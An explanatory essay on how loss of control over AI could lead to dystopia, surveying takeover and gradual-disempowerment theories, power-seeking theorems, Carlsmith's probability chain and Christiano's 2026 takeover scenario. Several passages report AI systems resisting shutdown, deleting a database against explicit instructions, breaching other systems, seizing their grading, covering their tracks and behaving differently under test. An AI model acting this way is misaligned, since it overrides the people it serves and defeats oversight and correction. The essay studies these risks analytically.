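# Loss of control over AI as a route to dystopia: the evidence, and how to study it over decades

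## What loss of control and dystopia mean, and the steps between them

In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the founding memo of Stanford University's AI100 programme, Eric Horvitz noted that some people feared the rise of superintelligent machines that would not act as humans wish. He asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?", and what kind of research would help people understand the danger.

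Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control, and people have no clear way to regain it. A dystopia is a lasting state of the world in which people survive but live badly or have lost the power to shape their future. Horvitz's question links the two, but either can happen without the other. After losing control, people might regain it, die out, or live on tolerably, and human rulers can build a dystopia without AI.

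Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry that people could lose control of machines in the early decades of computing. Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he did so, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53, now law, counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce.

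### Agents, misalignment and control

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, while an agent can also look up the address, send the email and go on to the next task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight.

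An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. "Aims" here refers to behaviour and does not imply consciousness. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment arises. In goal misspecification, the developer sets a goal that imperfectly captures the intended one. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. In goal misgeneralisation, a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

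Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but people can lose control without it. Somebody might instruct a system to undermine human control, or a system might malfunction. Misalignment is also not enough by itself. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the scenarios they consider: the system has capabilities that could undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. A misaligned customer service chatbot with no access to other computers lacks that opportunity.

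Control itself gets less attention than its loss. Bengio and colleagues define it in their glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that earlier work on the subject mostly leaves the word undefined, which encourages the assumption that AI must gain whatever control humans lose. But enough disruption could leave humans without control even if no AI had gained it.

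### Competing definitions

Researchers and officials disagree about how bad a situation must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the term to systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The main text of the 2026 edition instead describes scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", although the glossary keeps the older wording. The new wording includes cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty or harm. The difference between "costly" and "impossible" matters a great deal when planning an emergency response, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole classification on it. The paper also argues that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction and could instead lock in anything from a dystopia to the complete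 marginalisation of humanity, which bears directly on Horvitz's question.

The European code of practice defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even temporarily. Read literally, it includes quite ordinary failures. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event, and an AI policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the concept "poorly defined to date".

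Loss of control can be active or passive, terms that Bengio and colleagues keep only in a footnote and the glossary. It is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems gain power against human wishes. Loss of control is passive when people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that their own control erodes. The extreme case is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions and work step by step until they can no longer steer the outcome, without any need for a hostile act. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active form and leaves related matters to a chapter on human autonomy, so it omits the route on which people are most likely to survive.

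### Degrees of loss, and two examples

The most detailed attempt to grade the severity of loss of control comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, the organisation's "Loss of Control Playbook", reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 contained enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. The team plotted these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees:

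- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure the team took from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for national-level cyberattacks on data, and adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
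- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent events. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues argue that deviations should not count as loss of control, because nobody in the literature they surveyed had such small events in mind. They allow that some deviations may be early warnings.

A small example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The user had failed to direct the system, so the case arguably meets the European definition. But regaining control was simple, so the case falls outside the definitions in both editions of the international report.

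Stix and colleagues' large example is CyberChain Reaction, a fictional scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux. An AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People pull systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. This would be a disaster of national scale or worse, but Stix and colleagues class it as bounded because people eventually get their infrastructure back. The deleted database and the disrupted ports differ enormously in damage, but both are loss-of-control incidents because they are recoverable. A permanent loss is different in kind because no later action by anyone restores human control. It might begin with less visible damage than a port shutdown.

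Apollo's scale is useful for sorting incidents but poor for recognising a dystopia, including this last possibility. Lacking better data, the team used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the plot cannot show a permanent event that does little economic damage. A society that grew steadily richer while its members lost all say over its direction would score low on both. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature.

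### What counts as a dystopia

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first influential classification of such outcomes in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted these outcomes into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but never reaches a more advanced stage), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises, but of a narrow and undesirable kind) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation drifts irrevocably away from nearly everything of value). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced this list with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Neither list has a separate class for dystopia. In the older scheme, a world that AI systems had seized and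 run badly would be a shriek, while gradual disempowerment is closer to a whimper. In the newer scheme, flawed realisation is the closest fit for both.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three kinds, according to what gets locked in: extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia ("a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form"). He applies "unrecoverable" strictly, and in the introduction he excludes even new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because humanity could come out of them.

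Ord then asks how many of the people living in such a world would want it. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes his three kinds with examples.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. It can persist because people who each act rationally may together produce a ruinous outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but has reason to keep it going, because the others would kill anyone who stopped.

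An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar fictional example, and the entry gives North Korea as an arguable real one on a local scale.

A desired dystopia is one that most of its members want. In an example from Bostrom, people outsource more and more to AI agents or to digital copies of human minds, until no conscious being remains in a society that looks as busy and successful as ever. On many theories of wellbeing, nobody would be left whose life could go well. The case is hard to fit under any definition of dystopia that requires people to survive, and on some readings it counts as extinction.

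Loss of control could in principle lead to each of these. Competition that no firm or state can safely quit would produce something like Alexander's society. If people were comfortable handing decisions to AI, the result might be a dystopia that most of them welcome. An AI takeover looks most like the enforced kind, except that the enforcer would be a machine, and it is not obvious how a count of human preferences would cover that case.

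Dystopia is usually easy to tell apart from extinction, because people are still alive, but it is harder to tell apart from a tolerable world run by machines. Suppose that AI systems grow the food, staff the offices and take most public decisions, and that people live well. If people can still change or end the arrangement, they have delegated a great deal without losing control. If they cannot, their comfort depends on systems they are unable to correct, and by the definition given at the start they live in a dystopia, even though it is pleasant. Many people would reject that label. The EA Forum entry says that the label depends on one's moral theory, and that a classical utilitarian might apply it even to a world where everyone permanently enjoyed the life of today's most privileged citizens, because that world would fall so far short of what was attainable. Given this disagreement, it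 makes sense to record separately how well people live and whether they can still change course, and only then to decide whether to use the word "dystopia".

### AI without a master and AI with a bad one

Discussions of dystopia often conflate AI that nobody controls with AI that a tyrant controls. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes both dangers. One is "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves people. To describe the other, he notes that chimpanzees are intelligent but still at the mercy of humans, and asks whether humanity would already have ceded control of its future to AI systems that outperform it at almost every task.

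To an ordinary citizen, life under a dictator who rules through obedient AI might feel the same as life under AI that nobody controls. But the dictator can still stop the AI, so this is not loss of control, which requires systems to operate outside *anyone's* control. Making AI systems more obedient and easier to shut down reduces the danger of uncontrolled AI, but it may also help the dictator. Evidence that governments use AI for surveillance or repression is therefore evidence about tyranny, and it bears on loss of control only if the rulers are themselves losing control of the systems. That could happen, because a ruler who delegates enough to AI may become a figurehead.

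### The chain of five steps

For loss of control to end in a lasting dystopia, five things must all happen, each given the ones before it:

1. Capable systems exist (C).
2. They escape human direction, or people hand them power (E).
3. People fail to regain control (F).
4. The result is dystopian: people survive, but live badly or cannot shape their future (D).
5. It lasts for generations or longer (L).

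By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence by some stated date is

P(C, E, F, D, L) = P(C) × P(E | C) × P(F | C, E) × P(D | C, E, F) × P(L | C, E, F, D)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A loss-of-control incident gets as far as step 2. Loss of control in the full sense requires steps 2 and 3 together. A bad decade that people or events bring to an end passes step 4 and fails step 5.

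Because the terms are multiplied, people who disagree modestly about each step can end up very far apart on the whole. For illustration, the product is about 0.59 if every term is 0.9, and about 0.03 if every term is 0.5. The conditions behind the bars matter just as much. Estimating step 3 from how easily people switch off weak agents would make the product too low, because the term concerns systems capable enough to have escaped or become indispensable, and these should be harder to bring back under control.

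Step 4 has outcomes other than dystopia, mainly extinction and a tolerable life, and the probabilities of all its outcomes must add up to one. A sound argument that uncontrolled AI would kill everybody therefore makes dystopia less likely. We can give takeover and gradual disempowerment separate chains of steps, multiply the probabilities along each chain, and add the two results, as long as we count each possible history under only one route. On the gradual route, people may fail at step 3 because they never try.

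No single kind of evidence covers all five steps.

| Step | Evidence that can reach it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems exist | Capability tests, measured trends, forecasts | No agreed level of capability marks the step |
| 2. They escape direction or gain power | Experiments on model behaviour, incident records, data on how much people delegate to AI | Laboratory settings differ from real use; delegation may be harmless |
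| 3. People fail to regain control | Records of how people contained incidents, theory, historical comparison | Contained incidents involve systems that people could contain |
| 4. The result is dystopian | Theory, history of societies whose members lost power, moral argument | The verdict depends partly on values |
| 5. It lasts | History of long-lived regimes and institutions, theory | No past regime had advanced AI |

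The three conditions that Bengio and colleagues name (capabilities, propensity and opportunity) belong to steps 1 and 2, the steps that researchers can observe directly. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its evaluators, and an auditor can list an agent's permissions and the systems it can access. Even so, Bengio and colleagues judged that the evidence was not yet enough to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to a loss of control. Surveys and expert panels can address any step, including the last, but they collect judgements, which are only as good as the evidence and reasoning behind them.

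The later steps have no series of past cases to count. Ord told Fitch that to estimate a risk of about one per cent accurately, a scientist might want a thousand opportunities and at least ten occurrences, whereas an existential catastrophe allows no second trial. He concludes that people must rely on careful inference from the best available evidence. One way to do so is to watch for precursors, smaller events that should become more common if the large one is becoming more likely. For step 3, a useful precursor would be a rise in the time and expense needed to remove an AI system from infrastructure that depends on it.

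## Theories of sudden takeover and of gradual loss

Theories of how people might permanently lose control of AI describe either a sudden takeover, which might take only months, or gradual disempowerment over years or decades, in which each handover of power would look sensible at the time. The two kinds of theory differ on how AI systems come to hold power (step 2 of the chain), why people fail to take it back (step 3), and what kind of world any survivors would live in.

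### Why a system might seek power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot built only to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These aims would follow from its goal of winning at chess, without anyone programming them in, because a robot that has been shut down can't win games and extra computing power helps it find better moves.

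Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that many final goals give an intelligent agent reasons to pursue the same few intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring resources. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, greater intelligence does not by itself make a system's goals benign, and even a harmless-looking goal can bring the system into conflict with people.

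The argument holds only if a system plans ahead, has a goal that extends beyond the task at hand, and can gain power easily enough to make it worth getting. A bank account, for example, is much more useful to an agent that runs a company for years than to a program that translates one document and then stops.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states of its environment by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average, where each further step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The team defined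 the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

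Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and settle in any of three others. If the rewards of the four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up will then shut down for one in four reward functions. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the figure falls to one in a hundred.

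The general theorems do not assume that rewards are independent. They start from any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states. If the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. For a sufficiently patient agent, shutdown usually offers fewer options than staying on.

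These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement and found similar tendencies in any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. But both papers count possible goals without examining which ones training would produce. Developers do not pick reward functions at random, and they might well find one of the minority under which a system shuts down when told to.

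The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to the leading theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the fullest critique of such results. Much of his case is that an agent can have some reason to gain power without pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses its own. Most people have some reason to want more money, for example, but few rob banks to get it. In Turner's model, an agent that keeps its options open counts as seeking power even if it harms nobody, and the basic model includes no people who could lose anything.

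Defenders can reply that the worry never rested on the theorems alone, and that evidence about trained systems has to settle how far the tendency goes, but in saying so they concede most of Thorstad's point. Turner himself has since warned against treating the theorems as evidence about the systems developers actually train. The theorems do show that avoiding shutdown requires no malice or instinct for survival, but they don't establish how probable a takeover is.

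### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022; first version April 2021) sets out the full argument for the risk of takeover and assigns a probability to each premise. Carlsmith tried to avoid models of utility maximisation, on which both Omohundro and the theorems rely, and put less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden jump in capability or on one actor dominating the world.

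His premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans towards objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining or losing power would affect those objectives. The table gives his 2021 estimates for the period up to 2070, each conditional on all the premises above it.

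| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with high impact, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
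| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final probability changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. Someone who thinks alignment is twice as likely to be the harder problem, and so puts premise 3 at 80%, gets 10.3% if they accept the other estimates. Someone who instead trusts governments to contain the damage, and puts premise 5 at 10%, gets 1.3%. Raising premise 6 to 100% adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Reviewers who used their own estimates for the premises reached totals from far below 1% to over 75%.

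In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting the first two premises to 100% would have raised the product only to 9.9%. If he kept the same structure, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four, so the change cannot have come only from expecting capable systems sooner.

Carlsmith's calculation does not give a separate probability for dystopia. Premise 5 already includes permanence, which is the last step in the five-step chain, and premise 6 combines extinction and a lasting bad life in one total. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims when it maps Carlsmith's argument. To estimate the probability of dystopia, the total must be multiplied by the share of catastrophes that people survive. If that share were half, the 2021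 figure would become about 2.6%.

### Christiano's takeover scenario

Paul Christiano gave a much more immediate account of takeover in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots usable, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two months earlier. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots". In such a situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

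Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, traces the motive to training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. He writes that this could lead agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks while pursuing goals that merely correlate with reward. He also writes that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a system to cheat more cleverly.

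Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) describes the next steps. If a task is hard enough, the surest way for a system to get a high score is to take over the grading. If people would object, the system has reason to compromise the whole company unnoticed, and then perhaps to keep expanding to protect what it has taken. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's continuation of the story, in which the AI spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and the process accelerates until it displaces humanity. Along the way, systems that treat people as the main obstacle would prefer people to be distracted and the tools they rely on to be hacked.

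Christiano sees a limited precedent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached the software platform Hugging Face. According to a summary published with the lectures, the breach followed almost the same course, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for a full takeover.

The second lecture was about why such an attempt might succeed. Christiano argued that, if recent progress is any guide, the world could within four years contain billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists the means he had in mind: cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new weapons, and control of robots and other infrastructure.

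Shutting the systems down may be difficult because somebody has to decide to do it and others have to cooperate. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI could play groups with conflicting goals off against each other. During an emergency shutdown, an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether AI had caused the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing it.

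His probabilities need reading with their conditions, which differ from one occasion to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Period and condition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% and 15% | One year and three years, all things considered |
| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip" | If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could |
| 16 November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | The next year |
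| 16 November | "Significantly more than" 10% | The next year, if developers take no precautions that would slow them much |

The September figures refer to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and the November ones refer to a takeover. Christiano gave the last two to Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Some press reports left out the conditions. El Diario de Sonora gave the coin flip as his probability for the coming years, although he had said he hoped the true figure was much lower. But he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

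*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also cited work by METR, which measures AI capabilities, on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) says that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data they could not publish, so outsiders cannot fully check this part of his case.

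Christiano says that any such figure is a subjective opinion and that he has no quantitative model behind it. His one-year estimate more than doubled in ten weeks, which shows how strongly it depends on the latest news about capabilities. The numbers are more informative when split into steps. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers did not slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence reached without a slowdown has well over a 30% chance of leading to one. A critic could accept his forecast of capabilities and still reject that estimate of the chance of takeover.

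Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, rejects a similar view. In his debate with Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* (2026), he argued that failures short of extinction would give people plenty of chances to learn and fight back, and that if a company could no longer stop its own system, a president could order a strike on it. Shapira answered that he could not see who had the power to stop the systems at all the companies. Christiano worries that AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. The dispute depends on how much time separates the first alarming failure from the first irreversible one, and Mowshowitz suspects that many readers doubt a breach could escalate at all.

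Mowshowitz also lists points at which the scenario could end well. A system might lose interest in further control once it has secured its reward, or it might judge the whole course too risky. People might also notice in time to reverse the damage. Christiano's argument requires that none of these possibilities reliably stops the scenario across a very large number of systems.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

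Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the view of AI behind Carlsmith's and Christiano's arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly, but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of applications and from adoption, and argue that adoption is only as fast as people, firms and laws adapt. They also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a highly capable system has only the power its surroundings give it, and that people can limit this power with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, much as they already do in cybersecurity and dangerous industries.

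This counts most against Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to entrust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. A system that took instructions far too literally, like Omohundro's chess robot, would fail at ordinary work long before anyone let it run a power grid.

Two replies weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Christiano's scenario begins on a developer's own computers, during training or testing, so it could happen before cautious customers adopt the systems. And a record of good behaviour on minor tasks is weaker evidence of safety if systems recognise tests and adjust to them, which Christiano says they already do. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies could still work inside a laboratory if developers apply them before the systems can get round them.

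Rapid progress on benchmarks does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim either, because the claim concerns how fast organisations change. Infobae reports Christiano's figure that AI systems now complete about 40% of a set of freelance jobs of roughly ten hours each, up from under 2% a year earlier. That figure measures what systems can do when somebody sets them the task. Patel pressed Christiano on the gap between capability and organisational change, asking why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

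### From takeover to gradual loss

Seven years before the Hinton Lectures, Christiano described a slower route in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the essay's first half, people lose control without any AI rebellion. Machine learning helps more with goals that people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, than with goals they cannot, such as real security or an accurate understanding of the world. Police forces reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, and companies' rising profits come increasingly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Every indicator improves while people gradually lose the ability to tell what is happening or change it. The second half, in which AI systems seek influence and eventually fail together in a crisis, is closer to a takeover.

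In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, he explained why people might be unable to reverse course after delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the collective system would be powerful enough to stop them from dismantling it. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world", he said, would be an AI that does not want the change rolled back. The handover would be voluntary, but later resistance by the systems could turn it into something like a takeover.

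Delegation on this scale does not have to end badly. When Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI Takeover* (2023), asked what a good future would look like, Christiano described groups of humans who still compete economically and militarily, but whose AI systems increasingly earn the money and fight the wars for them. The good and bad versions of this future would look alike from outside, but in the good one people would still control what the AI systems do.

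### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues developed this idea into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that large institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because of deliberate controls such as elections, laws and consumer choice. The other reason, which gets less attention, is that institutions have always needed people to do the work. Workers, soldiers, officials and audiences can withhold their effort, and an institution that ruins them can't keep running. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose that protection and have only the deliberate controls to rely on.

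**The economy.** Firms need workers and customers, so they have to offer wages and conditions that people will accept and make things that people want. Most customers get their money by working. If AI systems replace workers, more of the income, and therefore more of the spending, shifts to the owners of those systems. Firms also have reason to automate their own decisions, since waiting for human approval would make them slower than rivals that don't.

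People can lose economic influence even as their incomes rise. If an economy's total income grows from 100 units to 2,000 while wages rise from 60 units to 100, wage earners receive two-thirds more than before, but their share of income falls from 60% to 5%. With it, they lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run firms bid up the price of land, energy and other necessities until people can no longer afford them.

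**Culture.** Stories, beliefs and customs have so far needed human minds to survive. People create them, choose among them and teach them to children, so a belief that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. This check is weak, and many harmful ideologies have survived it. AI systems could remove it altogether by writing the stories, selecting what each person sees and keeping people company. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or suit the institutions that run the systems, and some might circulate mainly among AI systems, without needing human followers to survive.

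Governments need taxes, and most taxpayers earn their money by working. Governments also need officials to carry out policy and soldiers to obey orders, and both can refuse. Rulers have often made concessions to get these things, and the difficulty of holding down an unwilling population limits what they can do. A state that raises its revenue from AI companies and relies on automated administration and policing depends much less on its citizens' consent.

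States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are a partial precedent, though all of them have still needed human soldiers and officials. Many of these governments tax their citizens lightly and are not very accountable to them. Norway is a counterexample, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived. This suggests that institutions can outlast the state's economic dependence on its citizens, which helped create them, at least if the institutions are already strong.

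Normally people who lose influence in one system can use another to regain it. Workers whose wages collapse can vote for redistribution, and citizens under a bad government can organise, strike or move their money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at once, so that each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that receive most of the income can fund political campaigns and threaten to move abroad. A government that depends on them for revenue has reason to remove obstacles to further automation. People in a culture shaped by AI may come to see human oversight as backward or even unfair to the machines, which makes it harder to win votes for restoring it.

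### Would owners and voters keep control?

A natural objection to theories of gradual loss is that people would stay in charge if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its users intended. Owners would direct their companies through obedient AI systems, and voters would have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing automation to the horses that tractors replaced, but workers, unlike horses, can own shares and vote.

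The ownership half of the objection offers no reassurance to people who own no AI, because they would still lose power if a few thousand owners commanded everything through obedient AI. That world would be an oligarchy rather than a case of lost control. The owners' position is also less secure than it looks. Any who slow down to understand what their systems are doing fall behind competitors, and their property rights depend on the state staying willing to enforce them.

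Voters have a stronger case. A democracy could tax AI income, give every citizen a share and reserve certain decisions for humans, and it could do so while people still have enough economic power to insist on it. Coordination would be difficult, because a country that reserves decisions for slower humans may fall behind one that does not. Similarly, an adviser loyal to one person can recommend that they delegate more even when everyone would be better off if everyone delegated less.

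Still, the objection shows a gap in the strong form of the theory. If AI systems really obey, a large enough group of people can order them to hand power back, so the loss becomes permanent only if no such group ever forms or if reversal would be ruinous. Otherwise, a permanent loss requires systems that resist, as in Christiano's 2021 version. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most convincing as an account of how people could become dependent on AI.

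Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to gradual loss of control. If adoption takes decades, legislatures and unions have time to respond, and they expect many future jobs to consist of supervising AI. But a slow change may also cause less alarm, and firms have the same incentive to automate supervision as any other work. Researchers need to measure how much people already delegate to AI and whether they keep the ability to take decisions back.

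### What would happen to people

The two routes lead to different mixtures of outcomes. Writing on takeover focuses mostly on extinction. AI systems in conflict with people might kill them to end their resistance, or use the land, energy and materials that people need. They might also kill people by accident. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable. He adds that even if people survived, a takeover would end human self-determination. That outcome fits this report's definition of a dystopia.

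The main argument for survival is that sparing people would take very little of a powerful system's resources. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation able to build in space could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, replied in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024) that a system would still need a reason to give up even that much. He pointed out that the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, one of the richest people in the world, is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks.

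Christiano has argued that AI systems might need very little reason to spare people. Systems that learn from human writing might pick up a little concern for existing people, which would be enough when sparing them takes only one part in billions of a system's resources. They might also spare people in order to trade with humans or with other systems that care about them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the concern would take a form that people would welcome. In *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?* (2023) and related exchanges, he points out that a system could care about something close to human welfare and pursue it in a way that leaves no one recognisably human. The argument that sparing people takes few resources is also weaker early in a takeover, when the system has only the Earth's resources and its opponents can still fight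 back.

People who survived a takeover would not regain their freedom. If they could build one dangerous AI, they could build another that might threaten the first, so a system that spared them would have reason to keep them away from advanced computers and perhaps to watch them closely. This confinement could range from a guarded reservation to ordinary towns where certain kinds of research are impossible. It would take less effort for the system to neglect people, leaving them whatever land and energy it did not need. But land and energy are limited, and if demand for them kept growing, people could gradually die out without anyone deciding that they should.

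In his 2023 post *My Views on "Doom"*, which the Longterm Wiki summarises, Christiano estimated a 22% probability of AI takeover, which he kept separate from the risk of extinction. He also estimated an 11% probability that a takeover happens and kills most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. On these figures, about half the probability of takeover involves no such mass death in that period, although some of that half consists of later takeovers. These estimates are as subjective as his recent ones, but anyone who shares them should regard a takeover as about as likely to leave most people alive and powerless as to kill them.

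In gradual disempowerment nobody is fighting, so there is no motive to kill opponents, and comfort without power is a much more natural outcome, at least at first. People might live on dividends or state payments, enjoy excellent medicine and entertainment, and hold elections that change little. Whether this lasts depends on why the payments continue. While citizens can still enforce their claims, they are like wealthy pensioners. Once they cannot, they depend on institutions that no longer need them to keep paying out of habit, and competition for land and energy could leave them neglected. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could also end in extinction, if the economy keeps growing after people have lost any means of claiming a share of it.

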